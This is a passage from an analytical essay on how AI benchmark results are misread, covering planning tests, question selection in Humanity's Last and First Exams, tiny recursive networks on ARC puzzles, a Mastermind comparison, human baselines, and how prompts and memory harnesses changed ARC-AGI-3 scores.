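But the narrower claim covers much less. DeepSeek-R1 has the same basic design as the plain model DeepSeek-V3 and also writes one token after another, yet it solved 157 of those tasks. The design of language models therefore can't have been the barrier. At most, the barrier was how companies trained them, which has since changed. The slogan that language models can't plan is false of reasoning models, which are what most people now mean by "language models".

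The claim that reasoning models are still retrieving, only in smaller pieces, no longer rules out any capability if "retrieval" includes finding valid plans in disguised domains that the model did not recognise.

Kambhampati's practical objections have held up better. In 2024, o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more on average. Language models still need far more computing power than planners. Corrêa and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the planners ran on a single processor core. These differences are a good reason to use a planner where one will do, but they don't show whether the model can plan.

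Language models also aren't guaranteed to be sound or complete planners. A sound planner never returns an invalid plan, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Even a score of 100% on a test wouldn't show that a model has either property. People aren't sound or complete planners either, but we don't conclude that they can't plan.

Part of the problem can be fixed simply by having another program check the plans. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) combined o1 models with such a verifier and found that the combination solved more problems and guaranteed that any plan it returned was correct. But a verifier cannot show that no plan exists. When the group altered 100 Blocksworld problems to make them impossible, o1-preview identified 27% as unsolvable and produced a full plan for 54%. A verifier would reject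 those plans, but the user still wouldn't know whether to keep trying. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at recognising impossible goals.

Disguised problems also remain harder for language models. Every model that solved any of the 360 ordinary tasks solved fewer disguised ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Familiar words therefore still help models plan, but the difference is one of degree, since some models can now plan quite well without them.

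### Questions that models had already failed

PlanBench generated its problems without regard to whether models would get them wrong. Some other benchmarks consist of questions that models have already got wrong, so a low score on one of them is easy to misread as a high failure rate on that kind of task in general.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge from early 2025, is a clear case. According to The Decoder, its makers started with 70,000 questions, found that leading models failed 13,000 of them, and used 3,000 of those in the test after experts had refined and reviewed them. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) puts GPT-4o's first score at 2.7%. That score is very weak evidence of how often models fail at expert questions, because the makers had removed the questions that models could answer. On these figures, at least one leading model got about 57,000 of the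 original 70,000 right, or 81%. Later scores are more informative, since the makers did not choose the questions to defeat later models. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* reports that Gemini 3 has reached 48.4%.

Google researchers applied a milder form of this selection to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of 544 such questions, about a fifth of which are public. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote seed questions and kept each only if at least one of five models from earlier that year got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required "Shock Value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for such a capable system. The finished test has 136 families, each with a seed question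 and three close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The main score is much stricter. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times, for a total of 16 right answers. On this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models tested scored 18.6%.

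An average of 86%, down from 97%, is better than one might expect. Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have cleared only about 70% of the families (0.978^16). It cleared 92.4%, so its mistakes must cluster in a small number of families while it handles the rest almost perfectly. Clustered mistakes are better for users than random ones, because users can learn which kinds of question to avoid.

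The results show that the best models of late 2026 still fail at some questions that most people find easy, and give a good idea of which ones. Errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The 73% is partly due to the mix of questions, since 316 of the 544 include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

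The test cannot show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the selection removed questions that the five models always got right. How far this lowers the scores depends on why the models failed. Suppose each of the five models gets every easy question wrong 1% of the time, by chance. With 20 attempts per question, about 18% of questions would pass the filter (1 − 0.99^20), and the models would still score 99% on them when tested again. But if a model reliably fails some questions, the filter keeps them, and the score falls well below the model's usual rate. The clustering of Astra's mistakes suggests that the test contains both questions that models failed by chance and questions that they reliably fail.

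The results also don't support a claim that models are unable in principle to answer such questions. Each of the five best models solved every family at least once, which is direct evidence that they can answer them, but not reliably. Faisal reports that the human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' single-attempt scores.

Choosing questions because models fail them can also distort rankings. Google and Anthropic each had two models among the five that Kelly and colleagues used to choose the questions, and OpenAI had one. If new models fail at the same kinds of questions as their predecessors, the test may contain more questions that Google's and Anthropic's models get wrong, which might explain a little of Astra's lead. The problem could grow, because Google is running a public contest for everyday questions that current models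 still get wrong. Winning entries may shape later versions of the test, and a lower score on a new version would not mean that models had become worse. To estimate how often models fail at easy questions, a researcher would have to write the questions before testing any model and keep the ones that every model gets right.

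## Comparing specialised systems with general ones

A specialised system can beat a more general one at a narrow task, just as a pocket calculator multiplies faster than a mathematician. In two well-known cases from 2025, a small network beat a famous language model at a "reasoning" puzzle, but the two systems were not given the same test with the same preparation. Such results make news because readers assume that they were.

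### Two very small networks

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) described HRM, a network with 27 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has about 25,000 times as many. HRM produces a complete answer, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid, without writing out its reasoning, then feeds its work back into itself up to 16 times to improve it. Its design, inspired by the brain, links a part that updates slowly with one that updates quickly. The researchers, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, described HRM as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems". Posts about it drew millions of views.

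*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) replaced the two parts with one even smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and got better scores. The table gives the paper's main results. Sudoku-Extreme consists of very hard Sudoku puzzles, and Maze-Hard requires finding the shortest path through a large maze. ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's original set of coloured-grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version from 2025 that combines several rules in one puzzle. "Attention" is the mechanism that language models use to relate distant parts of their input.

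| System | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | unknown | 0% | 0% | 28.6% | 0.7% |
| o3-mini, high effort | unknown | 0% | 0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unknown | – | – | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Plain network trained like HRM | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
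| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau claimed only that TRM beats "most" language models on the ARC puzzles, naming DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the table supports this. Grok 4 did much better than TRM on both ARC sets, so the table does not support the popular claim that a tiny model beats the leading language models.

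### How the networks prepared

Both papers emphasise that the networks learned from only about 1,000 examples, but that figure counts only the original puzzles. The researchers also made altered copies. For TRM, each of the 1,000 Sudoku puzzles came with 1,000 reshuffled versions, or about a million grids in total. Each ARC puzzle came with 1,000 versions in which the grids were rotated, reflected, shifted or recoloured. These copies also give the network some knowledge of the subject, because practising on the same puzzle in many colours and orientations teaches it that the rule usually stays the same when those features change.

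The training data for HRM and TRM also included the worked examples from every ARC test puzzle, though not the answers, and the networks trained for many hours on altered copies of these examples. A language model gets a puzzle's two or three worked examples in its prompt and has to answer without further training. At test time, HRM and TRM generated answers for up to 1,000 versions of each new grid and submitted the most common ones. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), a technical note on the released TRM, found that this voting raised TRM's score by 10.75 percentage points over a single attempt.

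After training, the networks receive a new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, but not the worked examples, so they must already have learned which rule goes with that label. In the note's tests, replacing the label with a blank or random one reduced TRM's score to zero. Anyone with a new ARC puzzle would therefore have to train the network again before it could make an attempt, whereas a language model could start immediately.

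Each family of puzzles also needed its own trained network, so the row for HRM describes several networks with the same design. Even the same design did not always work for different puzzles. For example, the version of TRM that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes.

The table compares a system that trained for days on one kind of puzzle with systems that were given a prompt, so we can't infer from the result which would do better at other tasks. The result is still legitimate, because the networks were never given the answers they had to produce, and the ARC puzzles were meant to test learning a rule from two or three examples. Chollet's definition of intelligence also gives some credit for starting with so little knowledge.

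### Different tests in one table

The table also compares scores from different sets of puzzles. Wang and colleagues took the language models' ARC scores from ARC Prize's official leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles, but tested HRM on the public evaluation puzzles. The two sets for ARC-AGI-1 may not be equally hard, since nobody had adjusted them to match.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 set and 2% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 set when the foundation tested it. HRM therefore no longer beat o3-mini, which scored 34.5% and 3.0%. The hidden ARC-AGI-1 set has only 100 puzzles, so chance alone gives a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the two systems are best treated as about equal on that set. ARC Prize considered the drop from HRM's public score to be on the high side of normal. It did not conclude that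 HRM was useless outside the public set, because it would then have expected a score of about 10% or less.

The claims about Sudoku mix up two training sets. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues mention 1,000 training examples and then "nearly perfect performance" on complex Sudoku puzzles. The near-perfect result came from a network trained on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles, while training on 1,000 puzzles gave a score of 55%.

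The language models scored zero because they were asked to produce the finished grids themselves. Conventional programs could already solve the Sudoku puzzles. The researchers used one, called tdoku, to measure the puzzles' difficulty by counting how often it had to guess and go back, which averaged 22 times per puzzle. Finding the shortest path through a maze is also a standard exercise for programming students. A language model allowed to write and run code would only have needed to write a program of this kind for each task, which the models of 2025 could do.

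Leaving tdoku out of a study of how networks learn was reasonable, because its author had built in the rules of Sudoku, while HRM had to learn them from examples. The omission matters more when people cite the table as evidence about reasoning in general. Tdoku solves every puzzle but plainly has no general ability, so including it would have shown that a system can beat the 87.4% without general ability.

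The language models in these tables are also out of date. In October 2026, *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) still described pretrained reasoning models as struggling on both ARC benchmarks, and gave the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For that same month, ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2. A new method may still be interesting if it scores lower than Gemini 4 Argon, but the paper should include that comparison.

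### What drove HRM's score

To find out why HRM did well, ARC Prize ran an ablation study, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time and measuring how the score changed. The brain-inspired design, which had attracted most of the attention, contributed little. An ordinary network of the same size, trained the same way, scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned its settings.

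Repeatedly refining answers mattered much more. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from refining during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both were given only one pass to answer.

ARC Prize then removed all the training puzzles except the 400 in the public evaluation set. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so HRM kept roughly three quarters of its score without practising on any other puzzles. The foundation concluded that most of HRM's performance came from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". "Memorizing" is misleading, because the same post explains that HRM never saw the test answers. The network stored a rule for each puzzle, worked out from that puzzle's examples. Still,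 the result shows that HRM transferred fairly little of what it learned from one puzzle to the next, and one would look for such transfer in a general system.

The altered copies were essential, but HRM didn't need 1,000 per puzzle. It scored nearly as well with 300, and only about 4 points lower with 30.

HRM's result was impressive for its size and held up when checked, but the explanation for it did not. The brain-inspired part of the system contributed least, so anyone who had concluded in June that imitating the brain was the way to general reasoning would have been relying on the wrong part.

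### What small networks do show

The best comparisons in the two papers are between networks trained on the same data, because differences in their scores are evidence about the training methods and designs. On ARC-AGI-1, the plain network scored 21.0%, HRM 40.3% and TRM 44.6%. Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed TRM one part at a time. HRM's training uses a mathematical shortcut that adjusts the network using only its last few steps. TRM scored 56.5% at Sudoku with that shortcut and 87.4% when training covered a full cycle of steps. Doubling the number of layers made TRM worse, apparently because the larger network fitted the small dataset too closely.

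Such findings could help people build better general models, or at least cheaper special-purpose ones. ARC Prize gave TRM first prize for papers in its 2025 competition. In its analysis of that year's results, the foundation noted that networks of this kind are extremely small for how well they do on ARC.

A model with few parameters can still need a lot of computing, however. TRM has only 7 million parameters, but its ARC training took about three days on four H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that this was far more computing than the 2025 competition allowed. HRM cost ARC Prize $1.48 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, because each run included training.

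Others have since cut these costs. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network of the ordinary type used in language models, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It matched TRM's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The post's graph includes only systems that also train on the test puzzles' examples, which is the right comparison for a claim about efficient learning, though Vakde also boasts of beating many language models.

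### When general models prepare

Developers can also train general models for a particular test. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored about 5% earlier that year. Chollet wrote in the announcement that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and that ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

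Practising on the public training puzzles was within the rules, because they exist for that purpose. It makes o3 less different from HRM than it first appears, but it probably explains only part of the jump, since the puzzles had been online since 2019 and earlier language models that could have learned from them did badly. The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored about 53% at medium effort, well below the preview's score and well above GPT-4o's. It was a different model from the preview and ran with less computing, so the drop doesn't show how much the practice helped.

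Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. Practice on similar puzzles is a milder problem and much harder to detect. One sign of it is that Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours unprompted. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's competition, discusses such exposure as a new form of contamination.

Gemini 3's knowledge of ARC's colour code is strong evidence that its training data included a lot of ARC material. It is weak evidence that the data included the hidden puzzles, because the code also appears in the public puzzles and in many discussions of them. The main consequence is that, for this test, Gemini 3 was not a general model in the strict sense of one that gets the task without special preparation, so its score is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

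By November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. The test can no longer rank them. Practice on similar puzzles may have contributed to these scores, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

### The 2026 competition

The annual ARC Prize competition is a fairer contest between specialised systems, because every entry is tested on the same private puzzles with the same limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a 2026 target of 85% within those limits. The 2025 winner scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

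Four teams passed the target in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. The winning programs run offline, so they cannot use a large model over the internet. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. These general models ran under different conditions, so a difference of a few points means little. The specialised systems have roughly caught up with the leading general models on this benchmark, using hardware that costs far less.

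The entrants had worked for up to two years on a benchmark whose format and public puzzles they knew. Their success shows that engineers can now build cheap systems that solve new puzzles of this kind, but it is almost no evidence that Chen's system could, for example, plan a delivery round. The 2026 results also included a successor in spirit to the tiny networks. Faisal reports that this model, which has 76 million parameters and was trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

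### VERSES and the game of Mastermind

Companies sometimes use such comparisons to sell products. On 17 December 2024, the Canadian company VERSES announced in a press release that its Genius software had beaten OpenAI's o1-preview at Mastermind (VERSES, 2024). In this game, one player picks a secret code, which is a row of coloured pegs, and the other tries to guess it, learning after each guess how many pegs are right. VERSES used four-peg codes with six possible colours and allowed ten guesses.

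| | Genius | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Codes cracked, out of 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Total time | 5 minutes 18 seconds | 12.5 hours |
| Total cost | $0.05 (estimated) | $263 |

A gap of 29 games in 100 is too large to be luck, and there is no reason to doubt the figures. But VERSES drew much broader conclusions from them. Its chief technology officer said the exercise exposed "inherent limitations" of language-based approaches, and its chief executive called Mastermind indicative of the reasoning needed for cybersecurity, fraud detection and financial forecasting.

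With four positions and six colours there are 6^4 = 1,296 possible codes. A simple program can list them all, guess one, cross out every code that does not fit the reply, and guess again from what is left. This takes a few lines of code and a fraction of a second, and almost always succeeds within ten guesses. In the 1970s the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a strategy that never needs more than five. One would therefore expect a perfect score with ten guesses from both a program with no general ability and an excellent general reasoner. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the result should not change opinions about Genius's general ability.

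The result is some evidence about o1-preview. Ten different random guesses would crack under 1% of codes (10 ÷ 1,296), so cracking 71% shows real skill. It also shows that the model was unreliable at a game a careful beginner can win. Using o1-preview to play Mastermind this way was also very expensive. A sensible user would have asked it to write the short program instead, but VERSES did not report a test of that. The company also did not explain in the announcement how much of the game its staff had built into Genius.

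### The baselines a fair table needs

A table comparing two systems can only show which did better. Readers need several other baselines to judge whether the better system achieved anything, and what. The next table gives these baselines for VERSES's version of Mastermind and for ARC-AGI-2.

| Baseline | Mastermind | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | Under 1% | About 0% |
| Simple search program | Nearly 100% | 13.3% |
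| Best specialised method | 100%, within five guesses | 91.25% |
| Current general model | Not reported | 95.8% |
| People | Not reported | About 60% on average |

Random guessing shows how much of a score could be luck. It scores close to zero on ARC, where a random grid is almost never right, but averages 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

A search program can show whether a task needs more than a computer's speed. For ARC-AGI-2, Case and Danger describe one in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program has no neural network and looks for a short set of rules that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.3% on the public evaluation puzzles, where TRM had scored 7.8%, and cost a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. The program is simple only by comparison, since Case and Danger gave it hand-written pattern-matchers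 for things like shapes. Even so, its result makes it hard to treat a score of 8% as a sign of something only a learning system could do.

Comparing a new system with the best specialised method shows whether it has advanced the state of the art at the task, while a general model's score shows what a user could get without building anything. The general model should be current and allowed to write code if users would be, unless the claim is about what a model can do unaided. Researchers often can't afford to test the newest model, but they can at least give its published score and the date.

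The scores in the ARC column need careful comparison because they come from different sets of puzzles, and most of the scores are more recent than TRM. In October 2025, a fair table for TRM would have listed Grok 4 at 16.0%, or 29.4% with software built around it for ARC. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper deserves credit for including both figures.

Leaving out the strongest rival can distort a whole field's results. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim measured this in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024). Engineers use such equations to calculate how air or water flows, and researchers have tried to speed up the calculations with machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, and judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

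They required comparisons to be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against a standard method that is efficient for the problem. A conventional solver can nearly always be made faster by accepting a rougher answer, so a learned method that is 100 times faster than a very precise solver may be no faster than the same solver run at the learned method's accuracy. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish negative results, so the literature made the methods look better than they were.

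The 79% figure applies to one branch of computational physics, and the rate for puzzle papers may differ. But the incentives are similar, because researchers know their own method best and spend months improving it, while spending far less time on the rival method. VERSES's comparison would fail the second rule, since a language model writing out its reasoning is not an efficient way to play Mastermind.

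### Choosing the people

"Human-level" can mean the level of an average adult, a practised amateur, a professional or a group. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the foundation's study with people found every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle solvable by humans with no prior training. This means that some people solved each puzzle, not that an ordinary person would score 100%. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2025, it put the average test-taker's score at about 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 95.8%, is therefore well above the average test-taker but below the 100% that the test-takers achieved as a group. Either comparison is legitimate if the writer explains which one is meant.

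In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models and found shortcomings in how researchers had collected and reported them. They recommend first deciding which population the baseline should represent, then recruiting enough suitable people, giving people and models comparable versions of the test, and reporting the uncertainty in both human and model scores. The paper includes a checklist for doing this.

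The right group of people to compare a system with depends on the claim. A claim that a system can do what most people can should be tested against a broad sample of adults. A company that wants to replace its fraud investigators needs to know how well those investigators do with their usual software and a normal amount of time. Students paid by the task on a website are a convenient but often poor substitute for either group, particularly if they earn the same whether or not they try.

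Human scores also depend on preparation. HRM and TRM were trained on versions of the test puzzles themselves, so comparing them with people who have never seen an ARC puzzle is different from comparing them with people who have practised for a week. Researchers could report both human scores. The first would show how hard the puzzles are for newcomers, and the difference between the two would show how much practice helps.

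## Setting fair prompts, memory, tools and budgets

Besides the test problems, a model's score depends on how evaluators write the prompt, how much of its earlier work they let it see, whether they allow tools, and how they limit its time and money. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean finding the settings under which a model shows what it can do. Poor elicitation can give a capable model a very low score, and very elaborate elicitation can lead readers to credit the model with ideas that came from an engineer.

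The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

### Games without instructions

The foundation set up its own small studio to make the 135 games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys to press, can also undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits for the player to act. The games come with no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so players have to rely on basic notions such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity.

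The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To rule out lucky wins, the studio ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, and required that they never beat any level after the first.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games under agreements that the companies will not keep the data, according to its *Official Testing Policy*. The foundation reserves the other 55 games for its annual competition.

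The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% figure is for people as a group rather than for a typical person.

### A score that counts moves

The score measures how few moves a model needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each level that the model completes,

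level score = (human moves ÷ model's moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many moves earns 25% for the level, because the ratio is squared, which is meant to penalise trial and error. Official tests stop the run at five times the human count, where the level would be worth 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels, using twice as many moves as the human count, earns 25% of the credit for each, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10%. A score of 10% can therefore mean that the model completed more than half of the levels. A model that uses fewer moves than the human count earns a small bonus on that level, but the bonus cannot make up for levels it never completes.

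OpenAI estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so anyone who treats 100% as the level of an average person overstates that level by about a factor of two. Many testers never finished, and someone who finishes with one and a half times the median number of moves gets only 44%.

The score doesn't measure how long a player thinks between moves. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30, while a model can write as much reasoning as its settings and the tester's budget allow.

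### One sentence in the prompt

At the launch in March, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private games, which is too low to be useful for ranking them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok-4.20. The human standard was then the second-best of ten players. By late April the foundation had switched to the more lenient median, and it listed Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. GPT-5.4 had fallen to 0.20%, which the more lenient standard can't explain, so something else must also have changed.

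The foundation gave every model the same short prompt. The prompt said that the model was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that it should reply with the exact action it wanted. It ended with a hint: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model that used this hint would add notes to its reply, because the reply was the only part of its thinking that would be available to it later.

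ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in June that GPT and Gemini models missed the prompt's hint that they could carry information forward. They followed the instruction literally and returned only an action, such as "ACTION1", so they left themselves no notes. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to make the hint explicit, but it did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000.

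GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% apparently comes from the old prompt, since the four launch models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 make six. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July with the new prompt. Part of that improvement may be due to the prompt, but measuring how much would require running GPT-5.5 again with the new one.

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the layout of a prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift the accuracy of one small open model by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive to layout, but the GPT and Gemini case shows that a prompt can still unintentionally put some companies' models at a disadvantage. A fair prompt should state everything the model needs to know about the format, since guessing what the tester meant is not part of the ability being tested. Testers can also try several wordings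 and report the spread of scores.

### What the harness threw away

The new prompt did not fix a larger problem with memory. OpenAI's staff found it when they examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the games.

The foundation's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters (64 × 64), so the model could never see more than its last 42 pictures. By comparison, people need about 50 moves on a late level of one public game.

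OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI identified the obstacle, removed it and tested the model again, as anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle should. The result only partly supports OpenAI's explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at these games than its earlier score of 7.8% suggested, but it was still not good at them, since its new score of 38.3% was below OpenAI's own estimate for the average human tester.

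The finding also casts some doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and concluded that the models noticed the effects of their moves but could not use them to understand how the game worked as a whole. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect, but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of acting on what it had noticed. A player that forgot each conclusion as soon as it moved would probably behave in much the same way.

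But forgetting doesn't explain every failure in the replays. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game with a wrong theory of what clicking did, and then kept to that theory on the second level, which required something else.

### 99.9% against 7.8%

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with two kinds of memory. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies. The "provider adapter" uses the model maker's own memory features, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

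| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness ($ thousand) | Cost, provider adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

More reasoning usually raised Astra's score a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the provider adapter. A researcher who had used only one harness would have reached the wrong general conclusion about how much reasoning helps Astra at these games.

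In the standard harness, Astra surprisingly did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be chance, because each figure comes from a single run. It may also be that a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the two figures come from different harnesses and admitted that her own publication had printed them side by side. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the foundation's results list, which shows 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column without naming the harness for either.

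Setting out the scores by model, set and harness makes it easier to see which ones can be compared.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
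| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

In a like-for-like comparison, with both models at maximum effort in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months. With better memory, the closest comparison shows a rise from 38.3% to 99.9%, but it mixes public and semi-private games.

Constantin's headline makes the opposite mistake and gives the harness too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same settings, so the harness can't have produced Astra's 99.9% by itself. Astra did need the better memory to get from 62.7% to 99.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to be a more capable model to score that high.

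Another comparison from July has the same fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, beating the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. But OpenAI got its figure on the public games using its own settings, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists 30.16% as a verified score, and the foundation's official scores come from the semi-private games. The harness and the games both differed, so the two scores don't show which model was better.

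### Whether the public games are easier

Adjusting for the difference between the sets requires knowing which is easier, but the foundation's 2026 documents conflict on this. The April paper describes the public games as intentionally easier for both people and AI. In June the foundation gave this as the reason Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones. But its testing policy now states that the public games are harder and that semi-private scores should therefore be higher.

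In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, which fits the April account. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private ones. If the policy is right, the semi-private score would be above 38.3%. The policy may contain an error, or the set on which models score higher may have changed as they improved.

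The question also matters for security. The foundation watches the gap between public and semi-private scores because a shrinking gap can be a sign that the semi-private games have leaked. To interpret the gap, it needs to know which scores should be higher.

### The "AGI era"

In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* praised the model's mathematics and coding but called its 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous". The score was real, but the harness had erased the model's reasoning after every move, so the result was weak evidence for a broad claim about what the model lacked.

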